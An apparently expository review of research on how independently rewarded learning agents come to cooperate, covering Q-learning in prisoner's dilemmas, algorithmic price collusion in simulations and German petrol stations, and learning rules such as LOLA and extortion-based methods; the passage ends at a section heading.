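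Each agent ends up comparing the payoff it got from mutual cooperation with the payoff it now gets from mutual defection. The correct comparison would hold the partner's action fixed, and defection would then have the higher payoff. The agents explore independently and exchange no information, but each agent's payoff depends on what both do, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link spontaneous coupling.

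To analyse the cycles, Banchio and Mantegazza approximated learning as a smooth process in continuous time and assumed that both agents start with the same estimates. Cooperation can then persist only if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

Above this limit, every starting point leads to defection. Below it, some starting points lead to defection and others to the cycles. Their formulas give the following values:

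| g | Exploration rate at which cooperation disappears | Share of time spent cooperating in the cycles, at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.67 | 99% |

A higher g makes cooperation easier to sustain because it reduces the gain from defecting, 2 − g, and increases the loss from mutual defection. At g = 1.8, an agent would have to act at random about two thirds of the time to escape the cycles reliably. Studies of Q-learning in games usually set this rate, ε, at 0.1 or less.

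In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) found less cooperation when the agents started with random estimates that could differ between them. With g = 1.7 and ε = 0.1, the final estimates from 1,000 runs formed two clusters, one from runs where the agents had reached the cycles and one from runs where they had learned to defect. Across a wide range of exploration rates, Conjeaud detected no coupling when g was below 1.4, although the formula allows it from about g = 1.1 at ε = 0.1. The detection method may explain some of this difference, but agents in the simulations also seem to reach the cycles only rarely when g is low.

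If agents cooperate because they update Q(C) too rarely, they should stop cooperating once they update both entries equally often. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that they do stop. An agent can update both entries after each round by working out what its other action would have earned against the same move by its partner. During mutual defection, Q(C) then falls along with Q(D). With this more accurate information about its own payoffs, the agent learns that defection is better and stops cooperating.

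### Equilibrium or recurring error

A Pavlov pair and a coupled pair may both cooperate in nearly every round, but they respond differently to defection once learning stops. A frozen Pavlov policy punishes a defection, so its partner gains nothing by defecting. A frozen coupled agent has no memory, so it repeats whatever action it favoured when learning stopped. If that action was cooperation, its partner can defect and earn 3.8 in every round instead of 3.6 at g = 1.8. The coupled agents' cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, because always defecting is the only equilibrium for agents without memory.

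The two kinds of cooperation may also change differently as training continues. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves that, in the very long run, memoryless Q-learners spend almost all their time at the stage game's Nash equilibrium as their exploration rate approaches zero. It attributes the cooperation in simulations to insufficient learning. In Barfuss and Meylahn's runs, by contrast, more pairs of agents with one round of memory reached Pavlov the longer they trained.

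This long-run result is compatible with Banchio and Mantegazza's finding that low exploration helps memoryless agents cooperate, because the two analyses concern different time scales. Banchio and Mantegazza hold exploration constant and make each learning step very small, which describes the typical path of learning over a limited period. In the long-run analysis, the learning steps have a fixed size, and the agents learn for long enough that rare sequences of exploratory actions push them into defection. If exploration is rare, these sequences can take far longer to occur than any simulation lasts.

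Whether agents cooperate also depends on how they explore. According to Conjeaud, Dolgopolov proved in 2024 that memoryless agents with ε-greedy exploration end up defecting in this long-run sense. With logit exploration, where an agent tries an action less often the worse it looks, some cooperation can survive, depending on the payoffs and the learning rate.

### Learning rate, exploration and starting values

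A low learning rate usually helps agents cooperate. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that varied the learning rate and the discount factor for two Q-learners, with payoffs of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2 and ε = 0.01. Cooperation was high when the agents learned slowly and gave future rewards a lot of weight, and they sustained it with the Pavlov strategy. It persisted at a lower level when slow learners gave future rewards little weight, even though later punishment should have little effect on such agents. Agents that learned quickly mostly defected. Near the boundary between high cooperation and defection, one agent often earned considerably more than the other, so the average payoff would not have shown that one was exploiting the other.

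When agents learn slowly, one bad round does not erase what they have learned about cooperation. Some randomness in learning also helps, because it can move agents out of defection. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) shows this in a single-round Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Agents that started by defecting switched to cooperation sooner when they learned from smaller batches of experience, which are noisier. When exploration is rare, the agents spend most of their time cooperating if R + S > T + P. A prisoner's dilemma cannot meet this condition, because T > R and P > S, so noise alone should not make memoryless agents cooperate most of the time in that game.

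More noise does not always help agents with memory either. In Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations, batch size had no consistent effect across settings. With learning and exploration rates between 0.1 and 0.2, batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds gave the best combination of speed and cooperation. An exploration rate of 0.3 led to little cooperation, while very low rates slowed learning.

Unequal exploration also made cooperative cycles less likely in Conjeaud's simulations of memoryless agents, especially when the difference was large. The agent that explored more learned sooner that defection earned a higher reward, and could then exploit its partner until the partner began to defect too. Most studies, including those by Banchio and Mantegazza and by Barfuss and Meylahn, give both agents the same settings, which may make cooperation look more robust than it would be between programs with different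 owners.

Conjeaud also considered letting the owners choose their agents' exploration rates. An owner gains by raising its agent's rate a little, because the agent can exploit its partner more often. If the rate is too high, cooperation disappears and both owners lose. In the simulations, owners therefore tended to choose more exploration than was best for them jointly. Even so, Conjeaud proved that whenever neither owner can gain by changing its rate alone, both earn more than they would at the stage game's Nash equilibrium.

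Starting values matter most when agents do little exploration to correct them. If neither agent explores, learning is deterministic, and whether the agents cooperate or defect depends on the starting values. With some exploration, the starting values still determine which of several possible outcomes the agents reach first. High starting values help in both mechanisms. They let Bertrand and colleagues' players escape constant defection, and Banchio and Mantegazza used them in all their simulations. A study that tests only high starting values and finds cooperation shows that cooperation is possible, but not how often agents would reach it from other starting values.

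The influence of the starting values may fade if exploration continues for long enough. Meylahn and Schäfer proved that, with a low enough learning rate, agents with one round of memory keep returning to every pair of policies in which each is a best response to some policy. They conjecture that the share of time spent in each pair eventually settles at a value that doesn't depend on the starting point. How long this takes depends mainly on the learning and exploration rates, and an experiment that ends sooner may still reflect the starting values its programmers chose.

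## Do pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high?

Repeated price competition is the most studied case of cooperation under private reward. Rival firms cooperate by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense. Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets in which a learning program sets each firm's price and receives only that firm's profit as its reward. Some of these programs learn to charge far more than the stage game's Nash price, while others end up at or next to it.

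### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Calvano and colleagues ran the experiment that most later studies build on. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make, and both set their prices at the same time in every period. Each customer buys from one of the firms or buys nothing. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

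The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. Under this formula, known as logit demand, a firm that raises its price loses customers gradually. Some go to the rival and others stop buying.

Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, uses the same market and gives its Nash price as 1.473 and its monopoly price as 1.925. If the firms could choose only between these two prices, they would face a prisoner's dilemma. The formula implies these profits per potential customer, with firm 1's first:

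| | Firm 2 charges 1.925 | Firm 2 charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 charges 1.925** | 0.337, 0.337 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| **Firm 1 charges 1.473** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

Each firm earns more by charging the lower price, whatever the other charges, but both earn about 50% more when both charge the higher price than when both charge the lower one. At the monopoly price, buyers pay 31% more than at the Nash price, and the share of customers who buy anything falls from 94% to 73%.

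In the experiment, the firms choose among fifteen prices, ranging from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each firm's agent is a Q-learner with its own table and a discount factor of 0.95. Its state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so its table covers 15 × 15 = 225 states and has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The agent sets prices at random at first, and its exploration rate then falls towards zero. A run ends when neither agent has changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods. With mid-range learning and exploration settings, runs last about 850,000 periods on average.

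Over 1,000 runs, the agents' average cooperation index, computed from profits, was 0.85. Two firms that both charged about 1.77 would get the same score, while random pricing would score only about 0.5. The result held across a grid of 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates, with the average index staying between 0.70 and 0.90.

The agents coordinated on the same constant price in 28% of runs, on a different constant price for each agent in 37%, and on price cycles, usually of two periods, in the rest. In about half of all runs, each agent's strategy was a best response to the other's at the prices they reached. Across all runs, an agent could have gained only 0.2% on average by switching to a best response.

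Calvano and colleagues also tested whether the agents compete when collusion cannot be an equilibrium. Agents without memory scored only slightly above 0.12, the score for choosing the available price just above the Nash price. Agents with a discount factor of 0.35, slightly too low for grim trigger to sustain the monopoly price, scored 0.16. These results suggest that the high prices depend on memory and patience. However, other Q-learners without memory have cooperated through linked errors, which Banchio and Mantegazza call coupling.

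Adding firms made collusion harder but did not end it. The index was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Collusion weakened most when one firm entered and left the market at random. In that case, the index fell below 0.60, the agents played an equilibrium in fewer than 10% of runs, and price cuts were often profitable.

### What happens after a price cut

High prices alone do not show why the agents avoid undercutting each other. Calvano and colleagues therefore took trained agents whose prices had settled and forced one to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period given its rival's price. After that, both agents followed their learned strategies.

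When one algorithm was forced to cut its price, its rival cut its own price in the next period. Both prices then rose gradually, and in most cases they returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The algorithm that cut first earned extra profit initially, but the low prices that followed made the cut unprofitable overall in more than 95% of cases.

When both agents had been charging 1.78, the rival lowered its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. After a small cut, both agents went below the forced price before returning to the original one. Calvano and colleagues interpret this as punishment, because prices that were simply drifting back to their resting point would be unlikely to fall further first. They also found a correlation of 0.76 between the harshness of the response and profits across their grid of settings. *Algorithmic Collusion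 Without Deterrence* reproduces the drop and return of prices but disputes that they are a punishment.

None of the agents learned grim trigger, which is too fragile to survive their exploration. The strategies they did learn almost always led back to high prices. In 92% of runs, the agents returned to their settled prices from every one of the 225 possible starting pairs of prices.

### Faster learning

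If firms changed their prices every hour, 850,000 periods would last 97 years. A firm could train its agent in a simulation first, but the agent would have to compete against a rival it had never trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents from different runs, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. As the new partners learned, the index rose again, to somewhat below its original level. The agents settled in less than a tenth of the time they had first taken.

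Q-learning is slow partly because it treats the fifteen prices as unrelated options, so an agent that finds 1.74 profitable learns nothing about 1.78. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Kevin Frick instead uses soft actor-critic, a method with two neural networks. The critic estimates how profitable each price is, and the actor chooses prices and learns from those estimates. Both work with continuous prices, so experience with one price also changes the estimates for nearby ones. The agents share no parameters, and each observes only its own profit and the market prices.

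These agents reached prices above the Nash level within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly pricing, but they colluded less than the Q-learners. Over 100 runs, the index ranged from about 0.10 to 0.60, with a mean of about 0.30. The mean is below the score for uniform random pricing, which Frick puts at 0.40, so the average profit is weak evidence that the agents learned to cooperate.

Frick therefore repeated the price-cut test and found that the cut was unprofitable in 36% of cases. The abstract describes these cases as simulations, but the main text and the notes to the results count individual agents' price cuts, pooled across runs. With two agents in each of 100 runs, there were 200 cuts, of which about 72 were unprofitable. High prices were mutual best responses only in runs where both agents' cuts were unprofitable. There were at most 36 such runs, and the true number could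 be much lower.

An unprofitable price cut does not by itself show collusion, because an agent that already charges the Nash price has nothing to gain from a cut, whether or not its rival would punish it. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level, 41% of cuts were unprofitable. The share fell to 29% after 30,000 periods and then rose to 36% as some agents learned to respond to price cuts.

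When a price cut was profitable, the gain was usually a few hundredths of a percent or less. But Frick averages the gain over 100 periods, so the short-term incentive to cut prices could still be strong. A 20% increase in profit in the first period would average only 0.2% if profits in later periods were unchanged.

Fast learning and high profits are not enough to show that agents have learned to cooperate. In Frick's simulations, agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, another neural-network method, reached a profit index above 0.80 in only about 5,000 periods. But they charged high prices whatever their rival did, so a rival could have undercut them without punishment.

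Banerjee trained agents with deep Q-learning. Each agent observed a summary of the last eight periods and chose among six moves, such as matching its rival's price or undercutting it slightly. Over 100 runs, the average final price was 1.646, or 38% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The agents lowered their prices when a rival did, and generally followed a rival's increases. The available moves may have helped, because they gave the agents ready-made ways to match and follow each other.

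### Algorithms that end near competitive prices

Other algorithms learn to compete. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) proves this for a class called mean-based algorithms. Such an algorithm in effect compares what each price would have earned on average against everything its rivals have done so far. It almost never chooses a price that would have earned clearly less than another.

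This rule gradually removes high prices. Both firms soon stop using any price that earns less than some other price whatever the rival charges. Prices that were worthwhile only against a rival using the abandoned ones then earn less than an alternative too, so the firms drop them as well. With logit demand and two other standard demand formulas, this continues until symmetric firms are left with the Nash price or one next to it.

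Mean-based algorithms thus avoid the error that keeps coupled agents cooperating. Q-learners can avoid it too if they update their estimates for every price after each period. Frick reports that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tried this and that prices typically converged to the Nash level.

Bichler and colleagues also simulated four bandit algorithms that their proof does not cover. A bandit algorithm learns from its own profits and keeps no record of its rivals' prices. The firms chose from 21 prices, and each pairing played for 250,000 periods in five markets, with ten runs in each. The table compares the results with those of the agents that remember prices.

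| Algorithm used by both firms | Remembers past prices? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (Calvano and colleagues) | Yes | Mean index of 0.85 |
| Soft actor-critic (Frick) | Yes | Mean index of about 0.30 |
| Deep Q-learning (Banerjee) | Yes | Price 38% of the way from Nash to monopoly |
| Upper confidence bound (Bichler and colleagues) | No | High prices on average, with large differences between runs |
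| ε-greedy, Thompson sampling or Exp3 (Bichler and colleagues) | No | Prices close to Nash |

The exception among the bandits, upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus to the average profit of each price and chooses the price with the highest total. The bonus is larger for prices it has rarely tried. Because UCB explores without random choices, two copies in the same market tend to try the same prices at the same time. Each copy's data on a high price therefore come mostly from periods when its rival also charged a high price, so it overestimates how profitable that price is. Neither copy keeps a record of the other's prices, so punishment cannot explain the high prices.

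The high prices disappeared when the two firms used different bandit algorithms. Prices ended slightly above the Nash price when UCB was paired with ε-greedy, and close to it for the other mixed pairs. High prices were also much less common when more than three firms used UCB. Real competitors may well use different software, so experiments that give every firm the same algorithm could overstate the risk of high prices.

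Mixed pairs that included a Q-learner also failed to sustain high prices in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). Two Q-learners trained together until their behaviour settled, and one of them then faced a seller run by a language model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The language model tried to establish high prices, but the Q-learner did not respond, and prices repeatedly fell towards the competitive level. Each condition had only ten runs of up to 1,000 periods, and a Q-learner normally needs far more periods to adapt to a new partner.

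However, differences between firms do not always help customers. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews studies in which collusion broke down when Q-learners met new opponents, but its own results support the view that unequal pricing technology can increase collusion.

Customers can also overpay before algorithms reach the competitive price. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms whose algorithms are certain to reach that price eventually. Before play begins, each firm chooses how fast its algorithm learns. A faster algorithm undercuts the rival sooner, but it may also lead the rival's algorithm to cut its price sooner, which shortens the period of high profits.

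This second effect arises when a firm gains more from lowering its price if its rival's price is low than if it is high. In the two-price game above, these gains are about 0.11 and 0.03. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that, under a further condition on the payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which both firms deliberately choose limited learning speeds. A proof that an algorithm eventually reaches the Nash price therefore doesn't guarantee low prices in the meantime.

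### Petrol stations in Germany

All the results described so far come from simulations or theory. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for an effect at petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had detailed price data but no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

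Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team tracked how often each station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

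Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. A brand's decision to support the software should affect whether a station adopts it, but should not depend on that station's own circumstances. The team estimated with this method that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

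Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software. Margins in those markets were almost 40% higher than in markets where no station had adopted it. If margins had risen just because the software was better at predicting demand or costs, they should also have risen at stations without competitors. This pattern is good evidence that the software weakened competition.

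An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), found that margins began to rise about a year after both stations in a two-station market had adopted pricing algorithms. The stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately with a cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. If the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting, we would expect both the delay and the quick response to cuts.

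The same pattern could have other causes. A programmer could write a rule that matches every price cut, which would discourage undercutting without any learning. German stations have had to report price changes in real time since 2013, so the data for such a rule are available. The delay fits learning only loosely, since even Frick's faster agents would need about six years of hourly prices if they started from scratch.

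The data also do not show which software each station used or what its designers told it to maximise. Clark and Ershov point out that competing stations may have bought the same software. If the supplier combined its customers' data, it could have coordinated their prices. The stations' higher margins would then come from the supplier's coordination, not from independent agents learning to cooperate from their own profits.

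## Can learning rules be designed so that self-interested agents cooperate?

Researchers have designed several learning rules that lead agents to cooperate even though each is rewarded only with its own payoff. Each rule relies on a condition that the designer sets up, which may be that every agent follows the same rule, that each knows its partner's payoffs, or that the agents train with a particular mix of partners.

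### Highest welfare from private payoffs

*Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) proves that agents can find the outcome with the highest welfare even if each sees only its own actions and payoffs. One of its examples is a wind farm whose owner wants as much total power as possible. Each turbine affects the wind that reaches the others, but engineers understand these effects poorly, and no turbine can observe another's settings.

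Under their rule, each agent stores a benchmark, which consists of an action and the payoff it last brought. The agent is also in one of two states, called content and discontent. Payoffs must be at least 0 and below 1, and a small number ε controls how much the agents experiment. In each round, an agent does the following:

- If it is content, it repeats its benchmark action, but with probability ε^c it tries a different one. The constant c is larger than the number of agents, so experiments are very rare.
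- If it is discontent, it picks any action with equal probability.
- If it was content and its action and payoff both match the benchmark, nothing changes. Otherwise the latest action and payoff become the new benchmark. With a payoff of u, the agent then becomes content with probability ε^(1−u), and discontent if not.

Higher payoffs are therefore more likely to make an agent content. The chance that two discontent agents both accept an outcome in the same round is

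ε^(1−u₁) × ε^(1−u₂) = ε^(2−(u₁+u₂)).

The exponent contains u₁ + u₂, which is the welfare of the outcome. Neither agent knows this sum, but they are most likely to settle together on the outcome where it is highest. To apply the rule to the cap game, we can divide all payoffs by 5. With ε = 0.01, the chances are:

| Outcome | Sum of scaled payoffs | Chance that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Both give | 1.2 | 2.5% |
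| Only one gives | 0.8 | 0.4% |
| Both keep | 0.4 | 0.06% |

Once both agents are content, they stay with an outcome until one of them experiments, which is equally rare in every outcome. With c = 3, each agent experiments about once in a million rounds. The agents therefore spend most of their time in the outcome they accept most readily. Marden and colleagues proved that as ε approaches zero, this is always an outcome with the highest welfare, whether or not it is a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, that outcome is mutual cooperation.

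The proof requires that, for any group of agents, the agents outside it can change the payoff of at least one member. Suppose one agent earns 1/2 from action A and 1/4 from action B, whatever its partner does. The partner earns 1/4 if both play A and 3/4 if both play B, so welfare is highest when both play B. But once the first agent has settled on A, the partner cannot prompt it to switch, so the pair can stay at the worse outcome.

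The agents exchange no information, but their payoffs must be on a common scale. If the designer recorded Rose's payoffs at half their size, the rule would give her gains half as much weight as Bill's.

A bigger limitation is that the guarantee holds only if everyone follows the rule. Suppose Bill follows it with the settings above, while Rose does whatever maximizes her own payoff. She keeps her cap and waits. Each time Bill tries giving and gets 0, he has a 1% chance of becoming content with it, so sooner or later he does. His payoff then matches his benchmark, and he goes on giving for about a million rounds. If he settles on keeping instead, Rose can give once and then go back to keeping. This changes his payoff twice and almost always makes him discontent, so he starts choosing at random again.

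In this way, Rose earns nearly 4 per round and Bill nearly 0, although he could guarantee himself 1 by always keeping. An agent following the rule never punishes its partner, so an owner who cares only about their own payoff has a reason to abandon it. This doesn't matter on a wind farm where one owner controls every turbine.

Other rules that use equally little information may be safer. In *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, Crandall and Goodrich analyse an algorithm that is not told the game or the other agents' actions. In a social dilemma, it learns to cooperate with copies of itself without letting selfish agents exploit it.

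### Influencing how a partner learns

Another approach gives each agent a selfish objective but makes it take account of its partner's learning. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known early method of this kind, usually called LOLA. They compared it with a naive learner, an independent learner that improves its policy in small steps. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ are the agents' expected returns, agent 1's naive update is

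θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁.

The gradient ∇₁V₁ shows how V₁ changes when agent 1 slightly changes each of its own parameters, and δ is the step size.

A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take a naive step, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, where η is the partner's step size. It then tries to maximise its return after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). This adds a term to the update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁ · ∇₁∇₂V₂).

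Here ∇₂V₁ measures how agent 1's return changes with its partner's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the partner's next learning step changes with agent 1's policy. Their product favours changes to agent 1's policy that lead the partner to learn behaviour that raises agent 1's return.

The cap game shows why this can produce tit-for-tat. Suppose Rose gives with probability q in every round, while Bill gives with probability x if she gave in the last round and y if she kept. Each time Rose gives, she loses 1 immediately but raises the chance that Bill gives in the next round by x − y, which is worth 3γ(x − y) to her. She therefore learns to give more often if 3γ(x − y) exceeds 1, which at γ = 0.9 requires x to exceed y by more than about 0.37.

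If Bill is a naive learner, he lowers both x and y, because giving lowers his payoff by 1 and he treats Rose's behaviour as fixed. The extra term in LOLA pushes x up and y down, since both changes make giving more attractive to Rose. If all three probabilities start at one half and γ = 0.9, x rises overall once η exceeds about 0.006. Bill then moves towards giving after Rose gives and keeping after she keeps. Without memory, he could not influence her learning in this game.

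Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents in 50 runs using exact gradients. LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat, while naive learners defected. The results were similar but noisier when the agents estimated the gradients from sampled games. LOLA also earned the highest average return in a tournament against other learning algorithms.

Unlike the rule for wind farms, LOLA gives an agent's owner a reason to adopt it. In the experiments, an agent did better by switching from naive learning to LOLA, and it gained nothing further by using a more elaborate version of the update to try to exploit a LOLA agent. However, the experiments compared only learning rules that make small gradient steps.

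To calculate the exact update, a LOLA agent must know:

- its partner's payoffs, which determine V₂
- its partner's current policy parameters
- how its partner learns, including the step size η.

Foerster and colleagues showed that a LOLA agent can estimate its partner's parameters by observing its behaviour, and agents that did this still learned to cooperate in a more complex grid-world game. But the LOLA update includes the partner's rewards even when it is estimated from sampled games, so the agents share reward information during training although each maximises only its own reward.

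### From extortion to cooperation

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) explain why taking a partner's learning into account can lead to cooperation. They found that an agent trained against naive learners learns extortion, making cooperation worthwhile for its partner but taking most of the gains.

The idea comes from William Press and Freeman Dyson. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, they discovered that a player who remembers only one round can force the two players' long-run payoffs into a fixed linear relationship. Suppose Bill uses this policy in the cap game:

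| Last round | Probability that Bill gives |
|---|---|
| Both gave | 0.8 |
| Only Bill gave | 0.3 |
| Only Rose gave | 0.5 |
| Both kept | 0 |

Whatever Rose does, Bill's average gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is twice hers. If she always keeps, both earn 1. If she always gives, she earns 2.14 and he earns 3.29. Always giving earns her the most, so if she learns from her own payoffs, she should learn to give, even though Bill gains more. Tit-for-tat is the special case in which both players gain equally.

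If both players use Bill's policy, they eventually both keep their caps and never give again. But each faces a partner that rewards giving, so each can earn more by becoming more generous. Two extortioners that keep learning can therefore push each other towards cooperation.

Meulemans and colleagues first tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with simple policies and exact gradients. An agent that took its partner's learning into account learned to extort naive learners, even if it began by always defecting. When two agents that had learned to extort then trained against each other, they began to cooperate.

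Agents also learned to cooperate when they trained in mixed groups of naive learners and agents like themselves, but they defected when the group had no naive learners. The study used 32 random seeds for these comparisons. Naive learners matter because an agent can see them change in response to its behaviour, and so learn that defecting now makes a partner less cooperative later.

This also explains when LOLA works. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts with its partner's current policy. If the agent simulates only a few learning steps, the simulated learner remains similar to the real partner, so the agent has incentives both to extort and to cooperate with an extortioner. When Meulemans and colleagues made LOLA agents look many steps ahead, only the incentive to extort remained. Two such agents tried to extort each other, and both earned little.

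The exact-gradient experiments assume that an agent knows its partner's parameters, but Meulemans and colleagues also developed a method that does not require this knowledge. The agent plays a series of episodes against a partner that updates its policy between them. The agent uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from earlier steps through the whole series, to track how its partner changes.

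The partner learns from many games played in parallel, so one action by the agent can affect how the partner later plays in all of them. The method therefore credits each action with the agent's own later rewards across all the parallel games. An earlier method, M-FOS, weighted present and later rewards differently, and agents trained with it in the same mixed group ended up defecting.

Agents trained with the new method cooperated with one another and extorted naive learners, without being told which kind of partner they faced. In another game, two agents collect apples that grow faster when somebody cleans a nearby river. After training in a mixed group, agents using the new method earned more and divided the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with earlier methods. Both experiments used only five random seeds.

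This version passes the test that LOLA fails, since each agent learns from its own observations and rewards. But it still requires two kinds of learner, naive agents that update quickly and others that keep their policies fixed for a whole series of episodes.

### Cooperation from a mix of partners

Weis and colleagues removed the separation between fast and slow learners. Their agents play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and use a recurrent network that processes the whole history of the game, so they can adapt to their partner during a game without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning. Each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1.

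Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy chosen at random. A fixed policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, each anywhere from 0 to 1, with one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learning agents received only their own rewards, updated their own parameters and had to work out from the game what kind of partner they faced.

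Weis and colleagues tested two learning algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard policy-gradient method. Predictive policy improvement (PPI) trains a network to predict actions, observations and rewards. The agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours actions that lead to higher returns. The PPI network was pretrained on 200,000 games between random fixed policies.

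With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues changed either of two features of the training, the agents defected:

| Training partners | Told who the partner is? | Result between learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Half fixed policies, half learning agents | No | Cooperation |
| Half fixed policies, half learning agents | Yes | Defection |
| Learning agents only | No | Defection |

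These results cover ten seeds. In the second condition, each agent received the exact probabilities of a fixed-policy partner, or a row of zeros for a learning partner. In the third, PPI agents also learned from random actions instead of practicing first on games between fixed policies, so it is harder to tell which change mattered for them. But A2C agents defected too, and only their partners had changed.

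Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation through extortion. An agent that meets many unknown partners learns to adapt to each one during the game. This makes it vulnerable to extortion by a partner that is learning over many games. Since both learning agents are in this position, each learns to extort the other, and the pressure from both sides leads to cooperation. They tested this explanation in three steps with PPI agents:

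1. They trained an agent only against random fixed policies. It learned to identify a partner's strategy and find the best response within a single game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, taking a larger share of the rewards by exploiting the frozen agent's tendency to adapt.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative, within individual games and over the course of training.

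The same test gave weaker support with A2C. In the second step, the new agent earned about 1.25 and the PPI agent about 0.9, but the new agent's irregular behaviour looked more like a complex trick than ordinary extortion. In the third step, pairs of A2C agents first moved towards cooperation, but some could later return to defection, depending on the random seed.

A simpler possible explanation is that the agents learned to reciprocate with the random fixed policies that resemble tit-for-tat, then behaved the same way towards other learning agents. Agents that were told who their partner was also met these policies and still defected, so experience with reciprocal partners is not enough to produce cooperation. But being told let those agents treat fixed policies and learning agents differently, which would stop a habit of reciprocating from carrying over, so the comparison cannot distinguish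 between the two explanations. The three-step test is better evidence for extortion, at least for PPI.

Another doubt is that the game has a fixed length, so an agent that sees the whole history could in principle count the rounds and defect near the end. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds are enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no fixed end, but larger networks might learn to exploit the ending.

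### Who chooses the training partners?

The agents in Weis and colleagues' experiment have no shared signal, because playing with random partners gives them no information about the other learning agent's payoffs or parameters. But the researchers chose the mix of partners because they expected it to produce cooperation, just as Meulemans and colleagues included naive learners for this purpose. The results show that self-interested agents can learn to cooperate in such a population, but they don't show that self-interested learning generally leads to cooperation.

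The choice of settings may also have helped the agents cooperate. For A2C, Weis and colleagues searched over learning rates and several other settings in each experiment and reported the best-performing combination. If they judged performance by the agents' rewards, the search would have favoured settings that produced cooperation.

In practice, each agent's owner would have to decide which partners to train it with. Training against varied partners makes an agent adaptable but also easier to extort, so an owner might prefer one that adapts less. Weis and colleagues suggest that the conditions for cooperation may arise unplanned, because large general-purpose models already train on varied data and learn in context. Their experiments did not test this, since they used small networks trained on a single game.

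### Language models that learn their own payoffs

Language-model agents can adapt during a game without further training. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) studied pairs of agents that both used Qwen 3.5-27B. In one experiment, the agents were shown each other's actions but were not given the game's payoffs. After each round, each agent was shown only its own payoff, with random noise added.

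In the main method, the agent infers its partner's strategy from the history of the game and estimates its own payoffs. It then simulates how different strategies would perform and chooses the best one. Kang proved that, under certain assumptions, agents that learn and plan in this way eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This does not guarantee cooperation, since constant defection is also an equilibrium.

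In the prisoner's dilemma, agents using this planning method followed the cooperative path 72.7% of the time in rounds 190 to 200, averaged over 20 runs. Agents that only predicted their partner's next move before choosing did so 15% of the time, and agents that chose an action directly never did. When the agents knew the payoffs, the rate was 99.5% with the planning method and 0% with the other two.

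The agents had private payoffs, but the designer used the prompt to give both of them the same cooperative strategy, including how to punish defection, and told each to expect its partner to follow it. Planning ahead clearly helped them carry it out, since agents using the simpler methods received the same suggestion and mostly failed. All three methods scored 100% in the prisoner's dilemma on a separate measure that counted any equilibrium action, including mutual defection, as a success.

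## How should results be counted across random seeds?

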